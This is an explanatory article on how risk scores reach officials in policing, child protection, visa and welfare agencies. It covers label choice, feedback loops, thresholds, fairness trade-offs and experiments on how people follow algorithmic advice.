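# Risk scores in policing, child protection, visas and welfare: when an official still decides

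## How a risk score reaches an official in four public services

Police forces, child protection agencies, visa offices and welfare agencies have more cases than their staff can examine closely, and many use risk scores to choose which ones to examine. A *risk score* is a number or band, computed from past records, that estimates how likely a person, place or case is to have a given outcome, such as a burglary, a child's removal from home or a fraudulent claim. The agency usually attaches an action to the score ("investigate", "extra checks", "refuse"), and that action is the *recommendation*. The score at which the recommendation changes is the *threshold*. In most of these systems a caseworker, police officer, visa officer or investigator, here called the *official*, is still responsible for the decision. Much of the dispute over risk scores is about what the official contributes.

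Some of the software is *rule-based*, meaning that people write the criteria and a computer applies them without predicting anything. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Indiana's welfare eligibility system, which applied rules on who qualifies for a public service such as Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes. To produce a *learned* score, developers collect past cases whose outcomes the agency knows, and a statistical procedure finds the weights that best reproduce those outcomes, so nobody has to decide in advance how much an earlier arrest or a change of address should count. Developers can also train a model on officials' past decisions, in which case it copies their judgement, including its biases.

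*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes Structured Decision Making, the most common risk tool in US child protection, as a simple sum. A worker fills in standard items, each of which adds or deducts points, and many states and counties use the same weights.

### A patrol area, or a name on a police list

Place-based prediction starts from records of the type, location and time of past crimes. The software divides a map into small cells and ranks them by predicted crime. PredPol, a commercial product that Wang and colleagues cite, is one example. A shift commander or patrol officer sees the highest-ranked cells marked on a map and decides whether to send a car there. The ranking has no bearing on the officer's decision about whom to stop on arrival. Lower-ranked cells still get a car when somebody calls the police, but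 they lose patrols that are not a response to a call.

Other systems score people, as did the Strategic Subject List that Chicago's police department kept until 2019. It gave people with arrest records a score of up to 500 for their risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or perpetrator. An officer who saw a high score had to decide how to respond, with options ranging from a home visit or an offer of help to doing nothing. The list did not bring people with low scores or no police record to officers' attention. Sorting cases into those that get scrutiny and those that get little or none is called *triage*, and all four services do it.

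### A call to a child protection hotline

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. The tool applies to "general protective service" reports, which the county may either investigate (*screening in*) or close without investigating (*screening out*). These reports made up 79 percent of the county's referrals in 2017, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019).

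A call screener takes down the allegation, checks the details against official data, adds any missing members of the household and looks up all the names in the county's data warehouse. Then the screener runs the tool, which produces a score from 1 to 20. What appears on the screen depends on the score and on the children's ages, as Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) explains:

- With a score of 18 to 20 and at least one child under 16 in the household, the screener sees the label "high-risk protocol" in place of a number, and the application sets the decision to screen in.
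- With a score of 1 to 12 and no child under seven, the label is "low-risk protocol" and the application sets the decision to screen out.
- In all other cases there is no default.

With a score of 12, the default is to close the report if the only child is nine, but the decision stays open if there is also a six-year-old. An intake supervisor can *override* either default by deciding against the recommendation. Once the county has screened a report in, neither the investigator nor any later caseworker sees the score.

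In the large, unnamed western US county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, a hotline supervisor first takes out the emergencies and the calls that allege no abuse or neglect. Most of the rest go to a meeting of a facilitator and up to three caseworkers, who have one hour for up to four referrals. The facilitator can open a dashboard that shows a risk score from 1 to 20, a colour from green to red and a band from "very low" to "very high". The team also has the caller's account, the family's earlier referrals and any criminal or court history.

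The team then screens the referral out, sends it to an informal assessment, or orders a formal investigation that must end in a finding. Screening out means no further action on that referral, but two or more screen-outs within twelve months are one of the grounds on which the next report about the family qualifies for team review. The county told facilitators to treat the score as one more piece of information and otherwise deliberate as before.

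The arithmetic behind this score is fairly simple. The model takes 460 facts about the household, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products to a constant to get a total *z*, and converts the total into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Developers fitted the weights to about 221,500 records from 2010 to 2014, each pairing one child with one referral. They used LASSO, which penalises large weights and pushes those of unhelpful facts to zero. Race, ethnicity and disability are not direct inputs. Most of the predictive power comes from the household's earlier dealings with child protection. By design, the calculation uses nothing from the current allegation, although the team has heard it. The score can therefore be low for an alarming first report about a family without a file, or high for a trivial report about a family with a long one.

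Both counties' models estimate whether a child will be removed from home and placed in foster care within two years, but the officials who see the scores are deciding whether to investigate. Removal is a *proxy label*, a recorded event that stands in for what the agency cares about. This substitution is easy to overlook. On its public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the department describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years".

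Neither county uses its tool to rank children for placement. In Allegheny, staff no longer see the score by the time anyone considers removal, and the western county's teams choose only among their three responses. This may not hold for every agency, since Haim and Vaithianathan also cite research on models that other agencies use during the investigation, one step closer to a removal.

A *false positive* is a person flagged as high risk who would not have had the predicted outcome. Suppose, with invented figures, that callers report 1,000 children and courts will remove 50 of them from their homes within two years. The model flags the 150 children who score above a threshold, including 35 of the 50. The other 115 flagged children are false positives, and the model has missed 15 children who will be removed. A lower threshold would catch more of those 15 but also produce more false positives.

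### A visa application

The UK Home Office began rolling out a "streaming tool" for visa applications in 2015. *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (Bolt, 2017) describes the process. The applicant fills in an online form, then gives biometric data and supporting documents at an application centre. The documents go, on paper or as scans, to a decision-making centre, where an assistant enters the case and the tool rates it green, amber or red. An entry clearance officer then issues or refuses the visa.

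The rating came from yes/no questions that drew on data about known immigration abuses. The Home Office said the criteria included a list of nationalities, visa risk data and local attributes. Green meant low risk, with signs of past compliance. Amber meant the evidence was thin or evenly balanced, and red meant refusal was more likely. Amber and red cases required extra scrutiny, which could include verifying documents, telephoning a claimed employer or interviewing a sponsor.

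An officer still had to decide each green case. Managers had to review anomalies, such as a green application that was refused or a red one that was granted, but they did not have to review green applications that were granted. An officer who followed a green rating was therefore unlikely to hear about a mistake. Bolt warned that the tool could become a decision-making tool in practice. The Home Office denied that the stream determined the outcome, saying that officers had to assess every application whatever its colour.

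The Home Office suspended the tool in 2020 after legal action by two campaign groups, the immigration-law news service EIN reported. *An inspection of overstayers* (Tuckett, 2026) describes the Complexity Application Routing Solution (CARS), which the department now uses to sort several types of application. CARS compares an applicant's attributes with risk profiles that a Home Office team builds mainly from records of asylum claims by people who had already received visas and records of refusals for false statements, false documents or undisclosed facts. It then assigns the application to a "complex" or "non-complex" workstream and sometimes suggests a check. Between January 2024 and June 2025, CARS routed nearly 900,000 visit visa applications, 21.2 percent of the total, as complex.

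Non-complex applications go through the mandatory identity and history checks, and an official still decides them. The Home Office says that CARS only routes work. This is true, but Bolt, who led *An inspection of overstayers* as chief inspector of borders and immigration, points out in its foreword that the routing affects how much scrutiny an application receives. The Home Office keeps the profiles secret, including from applicants.

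### A benefit claim

An agency generally first checks a benefit claim against rules on income, residence and household, of the kind that Indiana automated. It uses a fraud score at another point, to choose which claims to investigate. Developers typically train the model on earlier investigations, with inputs such as the claimant's declarations, payment history and changes of address. An investigator works from a ranked list or a set of flagged claims and decides whether to ask for documents, call the claimant in, or stop the payment. The Dutch city of Rotterdam ranked people on benefits in this way until 2021. The threshold in such a system may depend only on staff time, with investigators starting at the top of the list and stopping when they run out of hours. Claims below that point get only the routine checks.

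Scores can also be used to allocate help, so a high rank does not always bring suspicion. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) mentions a profiling tool in Austria that could help caseworkers allocate places on employment programmes. In such cases, the person with most to lose may be the one who is not selected.

### What position the official holds

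An official can decide each case with the score as one input, as the western county's screening teams do. An official can instead review only the cases the system selected, as the fraud investigator does. The investigator can clear false positives but never sees the cases the model missed. In a third arrangement, the official signs an outcome the system has already produced.

In Allegheny, one tool puts people in all of these positions. A screener who gets a mid-range score weighs it with the other information in the case. A supervisor who opens a high-risk case finds the decision already filled in and can accept it without changing anything. An investigator sees only the reports that were screened in, and does not see the score.

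In Canada, software approves the eligibility part of routine applications for visitor visas from overseas, and an officer then assesses admissibility (for instance, whether a criminal record bars entry) and makes the final decision, according to Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Uses of technology across the department*. The officer takes the eligibility finding in these cases from the software. A case may be routine if the applicant was approved to visit within the past ten years, as the department explained in *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022). Officers fully assess the remaining applications.

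For some electronic travel authorisations, software approves the whole application using only rules written by officers, and no official takes part. The department states in *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* that none of its AI tools can refuse an application or recommend refusal. This safeguard means that an officer decides every refusal, but software may still approve eligibility without an officer.

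An official's formal role does not show how much they affect the decision. The *agreement rate* is the share of decisions that match the system's recommendation. An official with a rate of 95 percent could have read every file and reached the same view, or opened none of them. *Influence* is how much the decision would change if the score changed but the case stayed the same. A *nominal decision* is one that an official formally makes but that almost never differs from the system's output, whatever the case contains. Statutes differ in what they require of the official.

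*Automation bias* is following a machine's output when other available information shows it to be wrong. For example, a screening team might close a report because the dashboard was green, even though the caller had described a serious injury. Bolt's worry about the streaming tool was *confirmation bias*, a slightly different problem in which the official looks for evidence that fits the rating and gives too little weight to evidence against it. It can be hard to tell from a finished file which bias occurred.

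### Why agencies want scores, and the trouble with past records

The most obvious reason for using risk scores is the number of cases. The Home Office received more than 2.75 million visit visa applications in the year to June 2025, and Allegheny's screeners make more than 80 decisions a day. Canada's immigration department gave its growing number of applications as a reason in *Advanced data analytics to help IRCC officers* (2022).

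Agencies also complain of inconsistency. Allegheny County found that decisions varied between its screeners, and Haim and Vaithianathan treat such variation as a problem of legality because the outcome depends on who picks up the case.

The third complaint, missed danger, matters most in child protection. Before 2016, Allegheny's screeners had access to the county's records but could not read all of them for every call. The department reports that they screened out one in four of the highest-risk cases and screened in almost half of the lowest-risk ones. "Highest-risk" appears to mean a high score on the model, which screeners had never seen. If so, the figures measure how often screeners' decisions differed from the model's scores, which is weaker evidence of missed danger than a count of children who came to harm. They do support the narrower claim that screeners were not using the records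 the way a model would.

Wang and colleagues identify a less practical attraction of learned scores. Policymakers seem to avoid arguing over which criteria should count, because the criteria appear to come from the world itself. But the models learn from agency records. Arrest records reflect where police went as well as where crime occurred, and a child protection file exists because someone made a report and someone else recorded it. A model fitted to such records can reproduce old patterns of agency attention in its scores, and the officials who act on those scores create the next set of records.

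## What the score predicts and how past records shape it

Before an official sees a risk score, its developers choose an outcome to predict and the records to learn it from, fit a model, divide its output into bands and attach an action to each band. This work settles policy questions, including how many people an agency is prepared to investigate wrongly for each one who owes it money. Much of it looks technical, though, and the agency may hand it to a contractor.

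### Choosing the label

To train a model, developers need an outcome that the agency has recorded for thousands of past cases. No agency has a complete record of crimes, harm to children or dishonest claims, so developers use a proxy label.

Software that draws patrol maps is trained to predict recorded crime. An offence is recorded only if a victim reports it or an officer comes across it, and an officer then writes it down as an offence. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve*, conclude that such software predicts future policing rather than future crime.

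In Allegheny County, the child protection screening score predicts whether a child will be removed from home. When the score is checked against removal records, a high score counts as correct even if a court removed the child by mistake, and so does a low score for a child who suffers at home without anyone noticing.

Visa systems rely on past breaches and on events used as proxies for them, such as the asylum claims and refusals behind the Home Office's CARS profiles. A visitor may have good grounds for claiming asylum, and overstays that go unnoticed may be missing from the data. Refusals are earlier officers' decisions, so a profile built on them partly reproduces those officers' judgments.

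In benefits models, the label is usually a past fraud finding, which requires an investigator to open the claim, find a discrepancy and conclude that the claimant meant to deceive. If developers use all overpayments instead, the model will also flag people who tend to misread forms. The developer's choice of label can therefore decide whether honest mistakes attract a fraud investigator, which is a policy question.

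### Outcomes that nobody checked

Agencies often know the outcome only for cases on which someone acted, a problem statisticians call *selective labels*. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 benefit claimants, and 40 in each district are overpaid. Investigators check 400 claims at random in the first district and 100 in the second, finding 16 and 4 overpayments. If developers enter every unchecked claim as correct, the records show overpayment rates of 1.6 percent and 0.4 percent. A model fitted to these records will treat living in the first district as a sign of risk, although the true rate is 4 percent in both.

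Leaving out the unchecked claims would solve the problem here, but only because these investigators chose claims at random. Real investigators pick claims that look suspicious, so the overpayment rate among checked claims is not a reliable estimate of the rate among the rest. An agency can pay to check a random sample of claims, but that means investigating people it has no reason to suspect.

A refused visa applicant never gets the chance to show that they would have left the country on time, so the Home Office cannot learn which refusals were unnecessary. A child protection agency finds out if a child from a family it screened out later enters foster care, but it does not find out about harm that nobody reports.

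Records also go out of date. *Bridging the gap*, a review of machine learning in public services by Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues, points out that a new policy can change how staff collect and label cases, and that people who want to evade a fraud model will adapt to it. Agencies can retrain the model on recent data, but the review urges caution where the model's own output shapes that data.

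### How patrols feed the forecast

Predictive policing is the standard example. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, describe the type of model behind PredPol, which seismologists first used for aftershocks. In the version that researchers tried with police in Los Angeles and Kent, the forecast for a map cell at time *t* has roughly this form:

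rate = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(*t* − *t*ᵢ))

Here μ is the cell's background crime rate, and the sum runs over past recorded crimes at times *t*ᵢ. Each crime raises the forecast by an amount that fades with time; θ sets the size of the effect and ω sets how fast it fades. A crime recorded only because a patrol happened to be there raises the forecast in the same way as any other.

Ensign and colleagues (2018) modelled the resulting loop as an urn of coloured balls, which can be followed by hand. Red balls stand for neighbourhood A and blue balls for neighbourhood B. Each morning the police draw a ball, send their one officer to the matching neighbourhood and put the ball back. If the officer records a crime, the police add another ball of that colour.

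Suppose that an officer has a 60 percent chance of recording a crime on a day in A and a 40 percent chance in B. Those figures are invented, and they would justify spending 60 percent of patrol days in A. If *s* is the current share of red balls, the expected share of red among new balls is:

0.6*s* / (0.6*s* + 0.4(1 − *s*))

When half the balls in the urn are red, 60 percent of new balls are red. When the urn is 60 percent red, 69 percent of new balls are red, and when it is 69 percent red, 77 percent are. The share of red among new balls is always higher than the share in the urn, so the urn drifts towards all red. Eventually the officer almost never visits B, even though B still has two crimes for every three in A.

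The drift comes from counting A's higher crime rate twice, once in the number of visits and again in what each visit turns up. In the urn model, the police could correct for this by dividing each discovery by the probability that an officer was there. To make this correction, a real department would need to know how much its patrols add to recorded crime in each place.

Lum and Isaac looked for the same effect in Oakland, California. No complete record of the city's drug crime existed, so they built a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics, then used a 2011 national health survey to estimate its drug use. Estimated use was fairly even across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common in the largely non-white, low-income areas around West Oakland and International Boulevard as elsewhere. Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records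 for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents.

That result does not depend on feedback, because the imbalance was already in the records. *To predict and serve* also reports a second run that tested the effect of feedback. This run assumed that recorded crime rose by 20 percent wherever the algorithm sent patrols, and it added the extra crimes to the data for later forecasts. The gap between the forecasts for targeted places and the lower forecasts for other places kept growing. Because the 20 percent was assumed, the simulation shows what follows if patrols find extra crime, but not how strong the feedback is in a real city.

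### Would victim reports weaken the loop?

PredPol replied that it left out drug crime because officers can enforce drug laws selectively, according to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. Akpinar and colleagues report that the company also denied using arrest data, and that the makers of HunchLab, another product, said their crime data came from victims' reports. Supporters of the software say that patrols are meant to deter crime, not to generate arrests. In a Pittsburgh trial that Akpinar and colleagues cite, police made four arrests in 20,000 hot-spot patrols, which would add very little data to a feedback loop based on arrests.

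The Markup (2021), a news outlet that investigates technology, notes that the Oakland study did not use PredPol's actual predictions. It also reports that PredPol's founders found similar arrest rates for people of colour in Los Angeles whether the software or human analysts chose the hot spots. This is evidence that the software was no worse than the analysts, who may have had the same bias.

Lum answered some of the objections in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. Her Oakland data included drug incidents that did not lead to an arrest, and she chose drug crime because health surveys offered an independent comparison. More broadly, she argued that citizens' reports are also a skewed sample if some neighbourhoods report more of their crime than others.

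If residents also report crimes every day in the true ratio, their reports add an average of 0.6 of a red ball and 0.4 of a blue one to the urn each day, regardless of where the officer went. The red share then settles at about 65 percent, much closer to the correct 60, instead of drifting towards 100. Ensign and colleagues found that accurate reports remove the distortion completely only if the two neighbourhoods have equal crime rates or the model does not use what patrols discover.

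Akpinar and colleagues tested what happens when the reports are inaccurate. They used a 2014 survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, in which the share of victims who had gone to the police ranged from 13 to 33 percent across 19 districts. They simulated six years of crime, deleted incidents to match each district's reporting rate, and fitted a model similar to PredPol's. Each day the model picked the 50 map cells with the highest forecasts, about 5.7 percent of the city. The simulation included no patrols, so there was no feedback.

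The model predicted a fifth of the true number of hot spots in Usaquén, where 13 percent of victims reported the crime, and 26 percent too many in Kennedy, where 28 percent did. A cell in Rafael Uribe Uribe, another low-reporting district, needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy before the model predicted it as a hot spot. A much simpler model, which averaged past crime in each cell, produced similar errors.

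Dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate brought the number of hot spots per district closer to the true number, but the model still often flagged the wrong cells. A proper correction would need a survey in each of several hundred small areas. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes a more modest check, comparing an area's reporting profile with those of similar areas. An unusual profile is a reason to look into the area's records, but it does not show how many crimes are missing from them.

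Predictive policing can be fairer than ordinary hot-spot mapping, contrary to what critics expect. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, simulated 300 days in Baltimore and compared PredPol's method with two versions of hot-spot mapping. PredPol was the most accurate on average in seven of eight settings. In five, it was also the fairest between Black and white neighbourhoods, measured by average police share. But over time, its patrols became less evenly spread relative to crime in all eight settings. The same happened in six settings for maps based on one month of crime and in three for maps based on a longer history.

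In a simulation of Baltimore by Semsar and colleagues, patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods when PredPol used only records of aggravated assault, but in most settings they shifted towards white neighbourhoods when it used records of all crimes. Someone in a police department has to choose between those datasets, and a patrol officer will not know that the choice changed which areas are marked on the map. The simulation treated recorded crime as all crime and used a single reporting rate for the whole city, so it could not show the distortion found in Bogotá. The direction of bias in the real city could therefore be different.

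### Fitting the model

When developers fit the model, they choose which facts it may use and what counts as success, usually accurate prediction of the label. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues argue that public agencies should aim for better decisions instead, which can require a different kind of model. For example, the jobseeker at greatest risk of long unemployment may gain nothing from a training course, while someone with a middling score would find work because of it. A caseworker who fills places in order of risk will offer the course to the first jobseeker before the second, who would benefit more.

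### Choosing the threshold

The model gives each case a probability, and the agency sets the threshold for action. In Allegheny, investigation can be the default at a score of 18 but not at 17, although families with those scores may be almost alike.

A hypothetical agency has 10,000 claimants and overpays 200 of them. Its model flags 500 claimants for investigation, 80 of whom are overpaid. The other 420 face an investigation although their claims are correct, and the remaining 120 overpaid claimants are among the 9,500 whom nobody investigates.

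The model is useful by some measures. Picking 500 claims at random would find about 10 overpayments, and the model finds eight times as many. It also classifies 94.6 percent of claims correctly, but this means little here because a model that flagged nobody would be right 98 percent of the time.

If careful reviewers clear 90 percent of the wrong flags, they spare 378 people, and the agency wrongly sanctions the remaining 42. Even if the reviewers uphold all 80 correct flags, about a third of the 122 sanctions are mistakes. These reviewers reject three-quarters of the system's flags, so their decisions are more than nominal. But they can't catch the 120 missed overpayments, because they never see files that score below the threshold.

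### Equal accuracy with unequal errors

Suppose the 10,000 claimants are split equally between groups A and B, and overpayment is more common in group A. The model flags 40 percent of the overpaid claimants in each group, and 16 percent of its flags in each group are correct.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Overpaid | 150 | 50 |
| Flagged | 375 | 125 |
| Flagged and overpaid | 60 | 20 |
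| Flagged with a correct claim | 315 | 105 |
| All correct claims | 4,850 | 4,950 |
| False positive rate | 6.5% | 2.1% |

The false positive rate is the share of people with correct claims whom the model flags. An honest claimant in group A is three times as likely to face an investigation as one in group B. The cause is the difference in *base rates*, the shares of each group that are overpaid (3 percent and 1 percent). If *p* is the base rate, *v* the share of flags that are correct and *c* the share of overpaid people caught, then:

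false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *c*

If a model's flags are equally precise (*v*) for two groups and it catches the same share of true cases (*c*) in each, the group with the higher base rate (*p*) must have a higher false positive rate, unless the model flags nobody wrongly or catches nobody. *How to Fight Bias with Predictive Policing* (2018), a blog article, describes this pattern in scores for criminal defendants, where models flagged Black and white people with equal precision but falsely flagged Black people more often.

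The agency could instead insist on equal false positive rates. If the model still caught 40 percent of overpayments in each group and made 420 false flags in total, about 22 percent of flags would be correct in group A and 9 percent in group B. Investigators would then have reason to trust a flag less for someone in group B. This conflict concerns rates across thousands of people, so reviewers cannot resolve it case by case, and the agency has to decide which kind of equality it wants.

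The base rates may also be wrong. If investigators have checked group A more often, selective labels could produce recorded overpayment rates of 3 percent and 1 percent even if the true rates are equal. The formula would still hold for the recorded rates, but "equally accurate" would mean only that the score predicts the agency's records equally well for both groups.

### When capacity shrinks

In many agencies, the number of staff determines the threshold. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, examine how this affects groups that are unevenly spread through a ranking. They compare strict ranking, which serves the top category in full before moving to the next, with a weighted scheme that gives every category a fixed share of the budget. Under strict ranking, the relative gap between groups can grow without limit as resources run short, even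 if the absolute gap stays small.

One example uses shelter data from a large North American city and a rule that houses families before single adults. With housing for 5 percent of the shelter population, 5.5 percent of refugee claimants would get a place, compared with 4.4 percent of other people. An official may find this gap of about one percentage point acceptable, while someone in the second group who is waiting for housing sees that claimants' chances are about a quarter better. A weighted scheme cut the relative gap to 13 percent.

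Moon and Guha write about allocating help, but the same arithmetic applies to investigations. In a new example, two groups have 1,000 claimants each. The highest risk band holds 40 people from the first group and 10 from the second, the next band 60 and 40, and the third 100 and 100. An agency that can investigate all three bands reaches 20 percent of the first group and 15 percent of the second. If staff cuts leave time for only the highest band, it reaches 4 percent and 1 percent, even though the model and the claimants are the same. The gap has fallen from five percentage points to three, but people in the first group are now four times as likely as those in the second to be investigated.

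A weighted scheme is harder to defend for investigations than for housing, because it means investigating some people with low scores. But it would let the agency learn the outcomes of claims that a strict ranking would never select, which would reduce the problem of selective labels.

### Attaching an action

The agency also decides what happens after a flag, which can change the harm to wrongly flagged people even when the model and the reviewers stay the same. If the invented agency suspends payments as soon as the model flags a claim, all 420 wrongly flagged people lose income until a reviewer clears them. If it first asks for a missing payslip, most of them lose an hour of their time.

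The highest scores on Allegheny County's screening tool point towards an investigation, but the county also runs another risk model, Hello Baby. *AI Mismatches* (2025), a paper on spotting the harms of AI systems before anyone builds them, describes Hello Baby as part of a three-tier system of early help for families. A high score can therefore lead to an investigation or an offer of support, depending on which programme produced it.

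## Experiments in which people judge hypothetical cases

When an official orders an investigation after seeing a high score, the case record doesn't show what the official would have done without the score. An experiment can come closer to an answer. Researchers give two groups of people the same written case, show the score to only one group, chosen at random, and compare the decisions. They can also show both groups a score but make it higher for one, or attach a score that the rest of the file contradicts.

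If the decision is an estimate of risk, the score's influence has a simple measure:

influence = (average estimate with the score − average without it) / (score − average without it)

Suppose people who read a file without a score estimate the risk at 30 percent on average. The tool's score is 60 percent, and people who see it estimate 42 percent on average. The score has shifted the average estimate by 12 of the 30 points between 30 and 60, so its influence is 0.4. Influence would be 0 if people ignored the score and 1 if they copied it.

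Whether 0.4 is too much depends on whether the tool is right and whether its influence is the same for everyone. People can follow wrong advice. They can also follow advice when it fits a stereotype and discount it when it doesn't, which the public administration researchers Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc call *selective adherence*. If officials use a model this way, their decisions can be unfair even when the model is accurate for every group.

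### Telling good advice from bad

Much of the best-known work concerns criminal courts, which lie outside the four services but use similar scores. For their 2019 paper *Disparate Interactions*, Ben Green and Yiling Chen recruited 554 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants read short profiles of defendants and estimated how likely each was to miss court or be arrested before trial. The roughly half who also saw a risk score predicted more accurately than the others, but less accurately than the score alone. They also judged poorly how accurate the score and their own predictions were. In a second experiment that year, Green and Chen added loan applications and tried several ways of presenting the score. People still did not adjust their reliance on it to how well it performed.

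This fits what Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found in 2024 when they reviewed 106 experiments in many fields. On average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by a fairly small 0.23 standard deviations. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks and appeared where the system alone outperformed people alone. Where people alone did better than the system, the combination tended to beat both. An official who has information that the model lacks may therefore improve on its predictions a good deal, but one who sees only the model's inputs is likely to make them worse.

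More accurate predictions do not always lead to better decisions. In a later experiment with 2,140 lay participants, Green and Chen asked for decisions as well as predictions. One task was to approve or refuse government loans, which is fairly close to welfare work. The score led participants to give risk more weight against the programme's other purposes, and they gave out 8.3 percent less aid as a result. The reduction did not come from following a wrong score.

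Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people defer to a machine more than to a person. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants considered which teacher's contract a school should not renew, a decision that is also outside the four services. Participants saw a prediction about each teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In the first study, with 605 participants, people were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The result was the same in the second study, with 904 participants, and the third, with 1,345 civil servants.

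Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe this as a lack of evidence for automation bias. But they compared two sources of the same advice, so they cannot rule out that people relied too heavily on both. The result does count against the idea that officials give a number more weight because a computer produced it.

### Do overseers correct discriminatory advice?

The largest recent test with professionals comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) covers hiring and lending, again as a comparison for public services. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany, the "applicants", add up numbers against the clock and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. They then trained two kinds of model to predict the applicants' performance.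 The "fair" kind left out gender and nationality, while the "generic" kind used both and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly.

Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between the two applicants in 12 pairs, with advice from one of the models or with none. The better their chosen applicant had done, the more they earned. The researchers told users of the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, according to their conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024).

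Even when the advice was at its strongest, professionals chose the recommended applicant only about 55 percent of the time, barely more often than if they had tossed a coin. The researchers had predicted that professionals would follow the fair model more often than the generic one, but they followed both equally. Most would have earned more by doing what either model recommended:

| | No advice | Fair model | Generic model |
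|---|---|---|---|
| Lending: points repaid by the applicant chosen | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Lending: points repaid by the applicant recommended | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Hiring: sums solved by the applicant chosen | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Hiring: sums solved by the applicant recommended | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

Gaudeul and colleagues call this *algorithm aversion*, the rejection of advice that would have led to a better result. Their findings are less favourable than those of the 2024 meta-analysis, since professionals with advice did no better than professionals without it. However, the professionals' unaided choices were no better than random ones, so the task may have had little to do with their expertise. The models were also trained and tested on the same 528 applicants, and might not have done as well with new ones.

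The advice was weak, but it still changed who was chosen. Without it, professionals favoured women and Germans. With the generic model, they chose fewer women and fewer Italians. The fair model removed the gender gap, but German professionals still favoured Germans. According to the conference paper, the generic model turned the preference for women into discrimination against them. The full report notes this reversal among male professionals and describes the overall change as a reduction in bias against men.

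The EU Policy Lab, the Commission unit behind the experiment, wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice" (2024) and later stressed that they were just as likely to follow a biased system as a fair one (2025). Both statements are true, since professionals departed from the advice nearly half the time and still passed on part of its bias. A low agreement rate therefore does not prove that an official is filtering out discrimination.

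Participants followed advice more closely in a University of Washington hiring experiment, described in HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. They picked three of five candidates to interview, and their choices mirrored the racial bias of a simulated system. However, the four qualified candidates had equal credentials, so participants lost nothing by taking the advice, whereas the Commission's professionals had other differences to weigh and money to earn. A score may influence an official most in cases like this, where the file does not clearly favour one decision.

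### Advice that fits a stereotype

The clearest evidence that officials use risk scores selectively comes from judges. In a 2020 paper, Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan reported an experiment in which 340 US judges with sentencing experience read about a convicted defendant. Some judges read that he was relatively poor and others that he was relatively affluent, and some in each group also received a risk assessment. The assessment reduced the likelihood of incarceration from about 60 percent to 44 percent when the defendant was affluent, but raised it from about 46 percent to 61 percent when he was poor.

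The two shifts cancel out, so averaging over both versions would make the assessment seem to have had almost no effect. One possible explanation is that judges first saw poverty as a reason for leniency, then as a sign of danger once the assessment had turned their attention to reoffending. The experiment used a single written case, so it is hard to know how widely the pattern holds.

Green and Chen found a similar difference by race among their lay participants. When the score was higher than people's unaided estimates, it raised their predictions by about a quarter more for Black defendants than for white ones.

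Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for selective adherence in their second and third studies by varying whether the teacher with the worst prediction appeared to belong to an ethnic minority. In the second study, Dutch citizens followed the advice more often when it fitted the stereotype. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference. In the third study, civil servants showed no such pattern of selective adherence.

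That study took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on an algorithm that produced discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but they had no group of civil servants from before the scandal for comparison. Civil servants may always have differed from the public on this task, or the result of the second study may have been partly due to chance.

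Dutch police officers did respond selectively in the experiment reported in *‘Just like I thought’* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023). This experiment is the closest to one of the four services, because the officers used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. They trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explaining the recommendations had no effect on trust. Selten and colleagues argue that officers who do not follow the system blindly may catch its mistakes, but that a fair system will do little to correct biased officers. An officer's intuition is not always a stereotype, and may rest on experience that the system lacks.

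Selective use of advice is also difficult to measure. Imagine a lender who, without advice, chooses the German applicant over the Italian in 55 of 100 pairs. Advice for either applicant moves five choices in its direction, so the lender agrees with the system 60 times when it recommends the German and 50 times when it recommends the Italian. The advice has the same influence in both cases, and the difference in agreement, which can look like selective adherence, comes entirely from the lender's existing preference. Adherence would be selective in the stricter sense if advice for the German moved, say, ten choices and advice for the Italian only five.

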